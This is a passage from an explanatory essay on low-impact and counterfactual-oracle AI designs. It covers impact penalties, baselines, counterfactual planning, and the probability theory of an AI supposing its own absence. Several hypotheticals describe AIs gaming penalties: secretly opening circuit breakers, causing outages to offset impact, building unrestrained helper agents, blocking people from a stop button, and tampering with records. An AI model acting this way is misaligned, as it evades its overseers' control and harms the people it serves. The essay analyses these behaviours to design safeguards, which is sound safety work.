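All these measures rely on the AI's own estimates. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI a reason to alter its model of the world until its actions look harmless, and they think little has been written about this problem.

### Letting the answer through

Armstrong and Levinstein advise against trusting the obvious way to get useful work from such a system, which is to start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower μ until it does something. Even after a million small steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step could skip the safe range and make it dangerous. There may be no safe range, since even the news that an AI had done something could change economic policy or the future of AI research.

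The preferred approach exempts the AI's output from the penalty. If the AI sends a message O, the penalty compares P(V | X, O) with P(V | not-X, O). The second probability requires the same message to arrive without the AI, so a random device writes a message when the signal to switch on the AI fails. *Reduced impact AI* adds a precaution for long messages. A page of good advice would suggest that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had switched on the AI, so the condition must specify that the random device wrote the page. A whole-number percentage doesn't need this precaution, because a device choosing at random from 0% to 100% would print "20%" about once in 101 tries.

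The exemption fixes the problem in the two-variable example. If the random device prints "20%" and the operators can't tell where the number came from, they send the crews out and the chance of a failure is 10%, just as when the forecaster prints it. R is now zero, so the forecaster has no reason to lower its report to 19%. Other routes of influence still count. If the forecaster reports 99% and secretly opens a circuit breaker, the chance of a failure rises to 99%. The same report from the random device would send out the crews and leave the chance at 10%, so R is 0.89. Opening the breaker raises u only from 0.90 to 0.99, so it isn't worthwhile for the forecaster if μ is above about 0.1.

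The exemption does not protect against self-confirming predictions. On the hot, calm evening when a published 99% makes every household charge its batteries, a 99% from the random device would cause the same blackout, so R is zero. Since u is higher for 99% than for the harmless 5%, the low-impact forecaster publishes 99% and causes a blackout that the counterfactual oracle would have no reason to cause. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their method confines the risk to the message but does not make the message safe.

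Another proposal would exempt a successful result, provided it could have happened by luck. If the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one when the AI is off, the device will find the best performer one time in a thousand. The AI may make that success more likely, but the world afterwards must resemble one in which the device got lucky. In a further scheme, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser. This depends on each AI assuming that the other is absent.

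### Never starting compared with doing nothing

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the never-started world as one of several possible baselines, or states that designers compare with the actual one. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. An AI that has to preserve that state will interfere with changes it didn't cause. In a toy version of a conveyor-belt restaurant, such an AI takes a dish of sushi off the belt to stop a customer from eating it.

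A baseline in which the AI has done nothing from the beginning solves this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another problem, known as offsetting. In another toy environment, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the AI earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as impact as long as it stays intact. The AI therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A low-impact forecaster that could operate breakers might likewise issue its warning, collect its reward and then cause some of the failures that the warning had prevented. Offsetting is sometimes welcome, as in Naiff and Goel's example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again.

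Designers can avoid offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares the present state with what would have followed if the AI had skipped only its latest action. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cautions that inaction is not always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend, for example, will crash. In this case, comparing with a world in which the AI was never switched on works better, because the car would still be parked.

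Comparing with a never-started world has another advantage if the AI can build a helper. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an AI that builds a second AI and then does nothing. The first AI now matches the stepwise baseline at every step, so in the simplest version the penalty vanishes while the helper pursues the goal without restraint. Krakovna and colleagues compare projected futures as well as present states, which catches some delayed effects of this kind. The coarse-grained comparison with a never-started world needs no such addition, because it includes any change in the air pressure or the stock prices, whether the AI or its helper caused it.

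### Deleting the AI from a model

The gas in the wire creates a real chance that the AI is never switched on. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead puts the AI's absence in a model. The system first learns to predict, as accurately as it can, how the world responds to its actions. Its designers then have it use those predictions to build a "planning world" that is deliberately wrong in some ways. The system finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

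Holtman illustrates such an edit with a game in which the score is the sum of a green die and a red die. The edited model is the same diagram with a six on every face of the red die. The edit changes only the model, so no such die has to exist. In the same way, the planning world can leave out a stop button's effect on the AI. Pressing the button changes nothing in that world, so the AI has no direct reason to guard the real one. Holtman admits that indirect reasons can remain. An AI that plans to threaten people may still block their way to the button, because in its model people who can't reach a stop button give in more easily.

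In the oracle version described earlier, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen. To delete the oracle altogether, designers would need a model they can read and edit. Holtman considers a model that lists the physical objects around the system, so that designers could add a barrier or remove a weapon. They could delete the oracle's own computers from the list in the same way. If the learned model is close to a black box, as Holtman expects some to be, it has no entry for the computers that designers could delete.

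A wire that really can fail provides evidence that an edited model cannot provide. If the gas blocks the signal on a random 1% of evenings, the utility is running a randomized trial of its own forecaster, and the difference between blocked and ordinary evenings estimates the forecaster's impact. As with erasure, the utility will occasionally miss a warning. If the gas blocks the signal on only one evening in a million, that risk is negligible, but the trial yields a blocked evening about once in 2,700 years. The penalty then depends on the AI's model almost as completely as Holtman's planning world does.

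An edited model causes no missed warnings and can represent situations that no device could produce, but its errors are hard to find. Holtman suggests partly making up for the missing evidence by learning from occasions when people read an answer unrelated to the present question. For example, evenings when the operators asked only about another district could show how they behave when they know nothing about this one.

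### Four conditions in order of strength

Designers can suppose that more is missing than one AI. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people in a world without the oracle would have a reason to build another, so the next step is to suppose that nobody can build one. In the table below, each condition implies all those above it.

| Condition | Can designers make it happen? | What could test a forecast made under it? |
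|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the answer | Yes, by hiding a random share of answers | What happens after a hidden answer |
| This AI never started | Yes, by blocking its start signal at random | What happens after a blocked signal, if they save the inputs and run the AI later |
| No AI of this kind exists | No, once someone has built one | Records from before anyone did |
| No AI of this kind is possible | No | Nothing |

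The delay in the second row matters for training. After an erasure there is an answer to score, but on a blocked evening the forecaster writes nothing. The utility could keep that evening's weather data, wait a day, run the forecaster on the data without showing it the outcome, and compare its report with the outage log. Because the report is written after the outages, it can't have influenced them.

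One objection to the two strongest conditions is that they describe worlds too different from this one. A forecaster is an ordinary computer program, and a world where nobody could write one might have no computers, and so no modern weather forecasts or electricity grid. It is also hard to decide what to exclude. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that existing trading programs, and even people without machines, have produced self-confirming predictions, so a rule that removed every source of them would remove far too much.

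How much this matters depends on the question. In the article's example, a world without AI systems could still produce useful AI safety research, but not good policies for delaying the release of advanced AI. A proof that is sound in that world is also sound in ours, but a policy has to fit the institutions and companies that exist. In the district, the wind speed that brings down a line is the same in all four worlds, but the number of crews the utility will employ in ten years differs.

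A reader of the article proposed supposing instead that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. This would remove the reason to build a replacement while changing less of the world. The article suggests replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. The utility could use a printed card reading "12%", the district's average failure rate with the crews at the depot. The operators would then keep the crews there, and the forecaster would report 40% before a rough day. If the card read "25%", the operators would send the crews out every day, and the forecaster would report 10% before the same day. The utility could test either forecast by using the card on a few random evenings, but it would have to decide which card to print.

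## Whether an agent can condition on its own absence

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed penalty includes P(V | not-X), the probability of some state of the world given that the AI never started. An engineer can estimate this before sending the start signal, but the AI has to estimate it afterwards, when everything it observes is evidence that the signal got through.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a version of the forecaster that influences nothing. Suppose that nobody acts on its reports, and that its computers draw their power from the district they serve. Outages happen on one night in ten. On an outage night, the computers lose power half the time, and nothing else stops them. On other nights, technicians take them offline 1% of the time. Over 1,000 nights, that gives these counts:

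| | Forecaster on | Forecaster off |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 50 | 50 |
| No outage | 891 | 9 |

The right-hand column shows that the forecaster is off on 59 nights and that 50 of them have an outage, so the probability of an outage tonight, given that the forecaster is off, is 85%. An operator who finds the screen dark can use this figure, but the forecaster never observes its own screen dark.

### How the probability becomes undefined

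The argument that the forecaster cannot answer has four steps.

1. When the forecaster considers the question, it has evidence that it is running.
2. Updating on evidence in the standard way makes a reasoner certain of it. The forecaster therefore gives "I am running" a probability of 1 and "I am off" a probability of 0.
3. The probability of an outage given that the forecaster is off equals P(outage and off) divided by P(off).
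4. Both of these are now zero, and zero divided by zero has no value.

Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) describes the same problem with a die. Before the throw, you give an odd result a probability of 1/2. You then see that the die has landed odd, so you give an even result a probability of 0. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely still 1, but the ratio in step 3 is undefined. Hájek concludes that the ratio is a poor account of conditional probability, so its failure doesn't show that the forecaster's question has no answer.

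The argument also applies only when an AI must suppose that it is off now, that it never started, or that no AI of its kind exists. It does not affect a counterfactual oracle, which runs whether or not anyone reads its report. A forecaster that started this morning can suppose that it was off last night, because its observations need not rule that out.

### True whenever anyone thinks it, but not necessary

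Philosophers of language have studied a similar oddity in words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these words, "I exist" and "I am here now" are true in every context in David Kaplan's logic, because he requires the agent of a context to exist and to be at the context's place and time. Yet neither sentence states a necessary truth. If Mary says "I exist", she is right, but there are possible worlds in which she was never born.

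"I am running" works in much the same way for the forecaster. It is true whenever the forecaster considers it, but the forecaster doesn't run on 59 nights in 1,000. A night without the forecaster involves no contradiction. The forecaster can describe such a night as well as an operator can, but it can't discover that tonight is one.

English uses different verb forms for two kinds of supposition. "If I am off, my logs are wrong" is about what to conclude from a surprising discovery, while "If I had been off, the operators would have had no report" is about a different course of events. Designers who want to know what their AI changes need the second kind, but ordinary conditional probability is meant for the first.

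People plan for their own absence. Answering machines used to play the message "I am not here now", and the encyclopedia gives the example of a will with the words "if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead". The writer of the will is alive but expects the sentence to be true when someone reads it. The forecaster could do the same by writing a report each evening for the following night, to be posted only if the forecaster is off that night. When it writes the report, it still assigns a positive probability to being off the next night, so the ratio is well defined and it reports 85%.

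### Whether running is evidence of anything

One might object to step 2 that the forecaster learns nothing by finding itself running, since it could never have found itself not running. Philosophers have debated this point in discussing the fine-tuning argument for God, which starts from the claim that life could not exist if certain physical constants were slightly different. Elliott Sober objects that, given that we exist, the constants must be right for life whether they arose by design or by chance, so observing them favours neither explanation.

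The standard counterexample is John Leslie's firing squad, which Monton (2006) also discusses in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*. A prisoner finds himself alive after all the marksmen have fired. Suppose he thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance that they had agreed to miss, and that otherwise he had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. He should now be about 99.99% confident that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) traces Sober's view to a confusion about which information counts as background, and argues that his reasoning would lead us to reject obviously correct inferences in everyday cases. If the prisoner treats "I am alive" as background, his survival is certain under both explanations, so he learns nothing from it.

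The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives a gentler example. You are stranded on an island, and your mother tells you by phone that she was once stuck there for a week and ate the pink lacy mushrooms. You then wonder whether this happened before you were conceived. If it did, you would not exist if the mushrooms had killed her. It would be very odd if that made her survival worthless as evidence that the mushrooms are safe.

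The forecaster should treat the fact that it is running as evidence. It runs on 99% of nights without an outage and only 50% of nights with one, so it should lower its probability of an outage from 10% to 50/941, or 5.3%. An operator who sees the screen lit up should do the same, and it would be strange for the two to disagree when they have the same information. When there is only one instance of the forecaster, the rival principles of self-location, SSA and SIA, both permit this update.

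### Never being quite certain

Some philosophers would reject step 2 for a different reason. They hold that a rational person never gives a probability of zero to anything that could be true. Hájek replies that this rule makes standard updating irrational, since updating that way always produces certainty about the evidence. The rule would also make an all-knowing being irrational for knowing which world is actual.

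For the forecaster, the rule has a more practical drawback. Suppose it has to assume that its start signal never arrived, and it can't quite rule this out because a power surge might have started the computers instead. The signal fails equally often on all nights. When it fails, a surge starts the computers one time in a million on outage nights and one time in a billion on other nights. The probability of an outage, given that the forecaster is running without a signal, is then

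(0.1 × 1/1,000,000) / (0.1 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.99.

The ratio now has a value, but it describes a freak start during a surge, and the designers wanted to know about an ordinary night with the forecaster off. Making surges a thousand times rarer on every kind of night leaves the answer at 99%, because the answer depends on which bizarre explanation is most likely relative to the others, even if all of them are very unlikely.

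Hájek describes a geometrical problem of the same sort. Pick a random point on the Earth's surface, treated as a perfect sphere. The equator has no area, so the point has zero probability of lying on it. But if it does lie on the equator, there is surely a probability of 1/2 that it is in the western hemisphere. You could try to get this answer by conditioning on the point being in a strip around the equator, then making the strip ever narrower. But if the strips are wider in the west than in the east, the result is more than 1/2.

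His own solution is to reject step 3. He takes conditional probability as basic and derives ordinary probability from it, so a reasoner can have a definite value for P(outage | off) even when P(off) is zero. This avoids the division by zero but doesn't determine the value. Symmetry determines it in the equator example, but the forecaster has nothing so obvious to use, and there are at least three ways to find a value.

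### Going back to an earlier state of belief

The forecaster could return to the probabilities it had before it learned that it was running. This is also a standard response to the "problem of old evidence", which concerns evidence a reasoner is already certain of. Astronomers knew about a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. Conditioning on what they already knew could not raise the probability of the new theory, yet they took it to support the theory. Monton favours a solution in which the reasoner pretends not to be certain of the evidence, revises everything else to match, and calculates from the revised probabilities. He calls the result an "ur-probability".

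Monton shows how this works with a story in which God tells you that he used a random number from 1 to 20 to decide whether the universe would permit life and which color ball to put in a box. Numbers 1 to 9 meant a lifeless universe and a black ball, 10 meant a lifeless universe and a white ball, 11 to 19 meant a universe that permits life and a white ball, and 20 meant a universe that permits life and a black ball. You already knew that the universe permits life, but once you hear the story, you should raise the probability that the ball is white from 0.5 to 0.9. This requires considering all 20 numbers and then eliminating the ten that would have left the universe lifeless.

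The forecaster can likewise consider all 1,000 nights, exclude the 941 on which it runs, and get the operator's answer of 85%. Armstrong and Levinstein set up their comparison this way. They define P as a prior distribution over possible worlds, and for one of their measures they specify that the background information predates the start signal.

Monton admits that it isn't always clear what the ur-probabilities should be, especially for someone who has to pretend to be uncertain of their own existence. It is unclear whether to suppose that you never knew the fact or that you have forgotten it, and which other beliefs to set aside with it. This problem is acute for the forecaster. If it forgets that it is running but still remembers that the computer room has power, then the only nights in the example when it is off are the nine when technicians have taken it offline. None of those nights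 has an outage, so the probability of an outage is 0% instead of 85%.

Another difficulty is where the earlier probabilities come from. Monton points out that most people's confidence in God already rests on evidence that implies a universe fit for life, such as accounts of historical people, so they can't simply start from it. A forecaster that learned the outage rate from its own logs would have the same problem. It would have no logs from the nights when it was off, so it would estimate the rate at 5.3% and would need someone else's records to recover the true 10%.

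### Intervening, or moving to the nearest world

The designers could instead treat the absence as an intervention, in which someone switches the forecaster off by hand whatever the state of the grid. Switching off a forecaster that influences nothing neither causes nor prevents an outage, so the probability of an outage doesn't change. That probability is 10% if the forecaster starts from its original probabilities, and 5.3% if it first takes into account that it is running.

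An intervention avoids dividing by P(off), but the causal model has to contain a rule for what happens when the forecaster is off. In the district with repair crews, for instance, the rule would be that the crews stay at the depot when no report arrives. This is close to Hájek's proposal, because the forecaster keeps the rule even when it is certain that the rule doesn't apply tonight.

The philosopher David Lewis described another method, called imaging. Conditioning on "the forecaster is off" discards the worlds where it is on and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world where it is on to the nearest world where it is off. Like an intervention, imaging doesn't divide by P(off).

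The result depends on which world counts as nearest. If the nearest world has the same weather and the same grid, outage nights remain outage nights with the forecaster off, and calm nights stay calm. The probability of an outage is then 10%, as with the intervention. But if technicians arrange maintenance weeks ahead, while a single broken cable can cause an outage, one could argue that an outage is the smaller change. The 891 nights when the forecaster runs and the power stays on would then all become outage nights, and the probability would rise to 99.1%. A causal model avoids this ambiguity by specifying in advance what to hold fixed.

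Each of the three main figures is the correct answer to a different question. An operator who finds the forecaster off should use 85%. If the utility decided to unplug the forecaster for good, it should expect outages on 10% of nights. The right figure for tonight is 5.3%, because the forecaster is evidently running and has no effect on outages.

Using the wrong figure in an impact penalty could be dangerous. Suppose the designers compare P(outage | on), which is 5.3%, with P(outage | off), which is 85%. The forecaster then gets a heavy penalty of 0.79 even though it has done nothing. If it could open circuit breakers, it could reduce the penalty to zero by cutting the power on about 84% of the nights when the district still had it, which would raise outages to the 85% baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein leave open the alternative of using an intervention, which avoids the problem. If the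 forecaster intervenes after noticing that it is running, it compares 5.3% with 5.3% and gets no penalty.

### A switch that nothing else affects

Designers can avoid choosing between these methods by changing the hardware. Suppose the utility gives the computers their own reliable power supply, stops taking them offline for maintenance, and installs a random device that blocks the start signal on 1% of nights. Over 1,000 nights, the forecaster is off on 10, and one of those has an outage. It is on for the other 990, and 99 of those have an outage. Conditioning on the forecaster being off gives a 10% chance of an outage. Intervening also gives 10%, whether from the original probabilities or after the forecaster notices that it is running. So does imaging, provided the nearest world differs only in what the random device did.

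The unstable gas in Armstrong and Levinstein's start wire can do this job, as long as the grid's voltage doesn't affect it. But adding a random device is not enough if outages can still cut the power to the computers. The probability of an outage given a blocked signal would then be 10%, but a forecaster that found itself running would still put it at 5.3%.

The four-step argument still applies with the random switch, because once the forecaster is certain that its signal arrived, a blocked signal has zero probability and the ratio is undefined. But the switch makes the ways around this problem give the same answer, so it no longer matters which one the designers choose.

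The utility should check whether the switch is independent of outages using its own long-run records of nights when the forecaster was on and nights when it was off, not what the forecaster believes once it has started. By the usual definition, two events are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. For a forecaster that is certain it is running, P(off) is zero, so P(outage and off) and P(outage) × P(off) are both zero. Any event then passes the test, including an outage that cuts the forecaster's power half the time. Fitelson and Hájek, in *Declarations of independence*, note that conditions with zero probability have important consequences for what independence means.

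### What the forecaster sees while it runs

A random switch makes the bare fact of running uninformative, but a running forecaster observes much else. Suppose that each evening it sends a signal to an electricity meter in the district. The meter replies on 90% of nights without an outage and 20% of nights with one. After a reply, the probability of an outage falls to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%. On a night when the forecaster was off, it would have sent no signal and there would have been no reply. The methods now disagree again:

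| Method | Outages can stop the forecaster | Only a random switch can stop it | Random switch, after the meter replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition the original probabilities on "off" | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Intervene from the original probabilities | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Intervene after using all the evidence | 5.3% | 10% | 2.4% |

The last figure is the best estimate for tonight. The reply shows that the meter probably has power, and it would have had power even if no one had signalled it. To use this information, the forecaster has to translate "the meter answered my signal", which implies that the forecaster was running, into a fact about the grid that doesn't imply this. An impact penalty must also use the same evidence on both sides of the comparison. If the designers compared 2.4% with 10%, they would penalize the forecaster for an impact of 0.076 that came entirely from what it had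 learned.

Some observations can't be carried over like this, because the forecaster may have helped cause them. Suppose that on a rough day in the district with repair crews, the forecaster issues its warning, the crews go out, and the power stays on. It would be wrong to conclude that the chance of a failure would have been 0% if the forecaster had never started, since the crews may be the reason the power stayed on. But an estimate of 40%, the usual risk on a rough day with the crews at the depot, ignores that day's evidence about the storm.

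The answer requires an assumption about how the crews make a difference. Suppose that 10% of rough days bring a storm that causes a failure whatever the crews do, 30% bring one that causes a failure only if they stay at the depot, and 60% bring no failure either way. Since the power stayed on with the crews out, the day was not one of the worst 10%. The chance that it would have had a failure without the crews was therefore 30 out of 90, or 33%. To reach this figure, the forecaster has to use the evidence to work out what the storm was like, remove itself from its model of the day, and then run that model again from the beginning. This works only if the model separates the causes of a failure from the effects of the forecaster's own report, and a random switch on the start signal doesn't ensure that.

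### Two robots and a laser

Evidence that an AI gathers while running can also undermine a supposition about another AI. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for the Earth that a laser could deflect. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. They therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob, whose start signals can each fail. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one.

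The designers make Alice care only about worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the vertical coordinate, the laser misses, and a correct horizontal coordinate changes almost nothing. She can therefore report it without a penalty, even if she is highly confident that Bob is on. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, so both report correctly and the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or hid something dangerous in her coordinate, that would count as an impact even in a world without Bob, so the penalty still deters her.

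Alice can suppose that Bob is off without contradicting anything she knows about herself, and this works as long as she learns nothing about him. But if the two are mobile robots and they meet, each must act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to come up with complicated explanations for what they see, so their behaviour probably becomes undefined and they are unlikely to keep aiming the laser as intended.

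The ratio formula suggests why. If the meeting makes Alice certain that Bob is on, the probability that he is off is zero, and she would have to divide by zero. If she keeps some doubt, conditioning on Bob being off puts all the probability on whatever could make an inactive Bob appear to be moving, as it did with the power surge. She might conclude that someone has built a decoy. If she also thinks that person could supply the vertical coordinate, then her own coordinate would deflect the asteroid after all, and the penalty would give her a reason to withhold it.

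Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting each AI work out general rules for having a low impact in a world without the other, such as "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". The AI could then build a second agent that follows those rules in the real world, where the agent can meet anyone. But a rule can be harmless in one world and disastrous in the other. Their example is a rule under which nothing happens if an AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule looks artificial to us, but they know of no easy way to tell artificial rules from natural ones.

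### Imagined pasts that lead to the predictor

So far the AI has had to suppose its absence outright. A predictor can face a similar problem when its users ask about a past in which it would probably not exist. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) study models that are given an observation and predict what else people would observe in the same world. They want such a model to predict the work of human researchers, but worry that it might instead predict text written by a dangerous AI. One precaution is to describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips.

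Another approach is to ask about the past. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on older data, from a time when a very capable AI was less likely to exist already. They add in a footnote that if the model updates on its own existence, every past it imagines might somehow lead to its creation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose users want to read research from a world without advanced AI, so they ask about a world in which a nuclear war broke out in 2020. The war has a 90% chance of destroying the chip industry. If the industry survives, there is a 50% chance that someone builds the model. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1%. A model that ignores its own existence assigns a 90% probability to the industry having been destroyed. A model that takes its existence into account assigns 0.0009/0.0509, or about 2%. It therefore predicts research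 written after a war that the chip industry almost certainly survived, which is the world its users were trying to avoid.

This error would be harder to notice than a division by zero, because every probability is positive and the calculation gives an answer. But the answer is about a different world from the one the users had in mind. If the war ruled out the model's creation altogether, the probability would be zero and the calculation would visibly fail.

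An intervention would help here too, because the model could start from the world as it was in early 2020, impose the war, and work forward without requiring that anyone ever build it. But if the model was trained on data up to 2022, that data also covers two years in which no such war took place. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model might interpret the request as a question about an alternative past, or infer that the text is fiction or that a deceptive AI has tampered with the record. Training only on documents from before 2020 would remove the contradiction with later events, but a model that had inferred its own existence could still rule out every past in which nobody built it.

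## What the rival principles of self-location say about absence

When a random switch determines whether an AI runs, the AI learns nothing about the weather from finding itself running, so the different ways of supposing its absence agree. They may no longer agree if the utility runs several instances and their number depends on the state of the grid. Running may then be evidence about the weather again, and the principles of self-location disagree about how strong that evidence is.

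Carlsmith states SIA and SSA as rules for revising a prior, which here means the probability of each possible world before the reasoner considers which observer it is. For a world w, let P(w) be the prior probability, n(w) the number of observers whose evidence exactly matches yours, and r(w) the number of observers in your reference class. Under SIA, the revised probability of w is proportional to

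P(w) × n(w),

and under SSA it is proportional to

P(w) × n(w) / r(w).

Dividing each result by the total over all worlds makes the probabilities add up to one. Both rules then split a world's probability equally among the observers in it who could be you. Observers are counted at a single time, so Beauty's two wakings count as two observers and each instance of the forecaster counts as one.

SIA and SSA both pass a simple test of Carlsmith's. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in white rooms. After heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, while after tails all ten get red jackets. You wake up in a red jacket. Under SIA, one person could be you after heads and ten after tails, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of tails. Under SSA, people in red jackets make up a tenth of the reference class after heads and all of it after tails, which gives the same odds. Staying at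 1/2 would mean ignoring the fact that you were ten times as likely to get a red jacket after tails.

The example also shows why SSA needs a reference class that includes people you know you are not. If the class included only people in red jackets, everyone in it would be wearing red however the coin landed, and you could learn nothing about the coin from the color of your jacket.

### One instance in every world

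The two principles agree if no night has more than one instance and only instances belong to the reference class. In that case, n and r are both 1 on every night when the forecaster runs. Both rules leave out the nights with no instance and multiply the others by one, so they give the running forecaster the same chances of an outage found earlier, 10% with the random switch and 5.3% without it.

Adding people to the reference class changes nothing as long as every night has the same number of them. With three operators, the instance makes up a quarter of the class every night. But suppose each outage brings in twelve more operators the next day, and the class includes them. On an outage night the instance is a sixteenth of the class, so under SSA it should lower its probability of an outage from 10% to 2.7%, even though it has no new evidence about the wind or the wires.

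### Nine instances or one

Suppose the grid is outage-prone on half of all evenings and quiet on the other half. The engineers can tell which, and they run nine instances of the forecaster on each outage-prone evening and one on each quiet evening. Every instance gets the same input, which reveals neither the state of the grid nor the number of instances.

Under SIA, the outage-prone world gets a weight of 0.5 × 9 and the quiet world 0.5 × 1. An instance's credence in the outage-prone world, meaning its degree of belief, is therefore 0.9. Under SSA, it depends on who else belongs to the reference class:

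| Reference class | Share who are instances, outage-prone world | Share who are instances, quiet world | Credence in the outage-prone world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances only | 9/9 | 1/1 | 0.50 |
| Instances and 1 human | 9/10 | 1/2 | 0.64 |
| Instances and 10 humans | 9/19 | 1/11 | 0.84 |
| Instances and 1,000 humans | 9/1,009 | 1/1,001 | 0.90 |

A random start switch doesn't remove this disagreement, because the number of instances it starts can depend on the grid even when the switch itself doesn't.

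### Choosing a reference class

A good argument for SSA is that it allows people to learn from evidence such as the jacket without treating their own existence as new information. The utility knew at least one instance would run, just as Beauty knew she would wake. SSA also explains how observation can work in a very large universe, where every instrument has been misread by someone. The fact that somebody saw a certain reading is then worthless as evidence, but you can still assume that your own reading is probably typical.

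The standard objection is that nobody knows what the reference class should be. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) notes that enlarging the class moves SSA's answers closer to SIA's, as in the table, but that the boundary of the class seems fairly arbitrary. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) argues that the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts.

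Neal's main example is the Doomsday Argument, which uses SSA to predict an early end for humanity. Suppose you are about the 60 billionth human, and the eventual total is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 trillion. If all humans belong to your reference class, your birth rank is a thousand times as probable with the smaller total, so the probability of the larger one falls from 1/2 to about 0.001. But our descendants might settle the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. If that excluded them from the class, the argument might no longer count against settlement. Neal finds it ridiculous that the probability of space travel could depend on who we count as human.

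One could try to avoid the problem by always using the narrowest natural class, such as Beauty's own wakings, but then Beauty can disagree with someone who has the same information. Neal shows this with a prince who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days however the coin lands. If the prince wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should give heads 1/3, because he would see this on one of his two wakings after heads but on both after tails. Beauty stays at 1/2 under SSA with the narrow class. If both of them use a class containing all her wakings and all his, they agree on 2/5, an odd answer that changes if more companions join them.

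### The case for counting instances

Neal's Sailor's Child problem supports 1/3 without any memory loss. A sailor visits women in two ports and tosses a coin. After tails, he has a child with each woman. After heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know the order of the cities. Your birth was certain after tails but had a chance of 1/2 after heads, so you should give heads a probability of 1/3. Your mother would reason the same way, and she has no doubt about which person she is.

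The nine instances can have companions too. Suppose the district has nine substations, each with an engineer on duty every evening. In the outage-prone state an instance runs at every substation, and in the quiet state one runs at a substation chosen at random. An engineer who sees an instance running at her substation should have a credence of 0.9 in the outage-prone state, because she is nine times as likely to see one in that state. She needs no theory of self-location to work this out. If that instance has the same information as she does, it is hard to see why its credence should be 0.5.

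Now suppose there is only one reader, an operator in the control room, who picks one of the available reports at random. She sees a report every evening, so her credence in the outage-prone state stays at 0.5. An instance then learns that she has picked its report. Under SIA, its credence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, matching hers, because its chance of being picked was 1/9 in the outage-prone state and 1 in the quiet state. Under SSA with instances only, learning this lowers its credence from 0.5 to 0.1, well below hers.

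Halfers, who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, have the same difficulty. If Beauty starts at 1/2 and then learns that it is Monday, the usual updating raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Carlsmith gives a more extreme case, in which God has created you alone, in a red jacket, and is about to toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million people in blue jackets. Under SSA, with all these people in the reference class, you should be nearly certain that the coin will land so that God creates nobody else.

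### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA also has an extreme consequence. In a thought experiment of Nick Bostrom's, which Carlsmith retells, two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. Even if experiments favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, she would still bet on the larger one.

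The same thing can happen with the forecaster. If the engineers ran a million instances in the outage-prone state, each one's credence in that state would be 0.999999 before it had looked at any facts about the grid.

The objection is less damaging to SIA when the alternative is SSA, which has a similar problem. *Another presumptuous philosopher* imagines that we know we are alone in the universe and will survive until it ends. One theory predicts a much longer future than its rival, with a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SSA declares the shorter future a trillion times more probable, again without waiting for the experiment. SIA would preserve the physicists' even odds in this case, as SSA would in Bostrom's.

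Carlsmith concludes that SIA is the better of the two and that we should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's verdict. Neal thinks SIA's answer is correct when the theories differ in how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size, but that the example supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe. The forecaster's situation is closer to the fixed-size case, because the engineers change only the number of instances in one district.

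### Asking only whether someone has this evidence

Neal would drop both principles. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly your knowledge and memories. The rule leaves out indexical information, the kind people express with words such as "I" and "now", so you don't condition on the fact that you are that person. It needs no reference class.

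For people, the rule usually gives the same answer as SIA. Beauty's two wakings always differ in some detail, such as whether a fly is crawling up the wall or down it. Any exact combination of details is very unlikely on a given day, so it is almost exactly twice as likely to occur at some point if she wakes twice. The probability of heads is then 1/3.

The answer changes when exact copies are possible. Let q be the probability that a given instance receives exactly the same input as this one. The probability that at least one instance receives this input is q in the quiet world and 1 − (1 − q)^9 in the outage-prone world, which has nine instances. If all instances receive identical input, q and both probabilities are 1, so the credence stays at 0.5.

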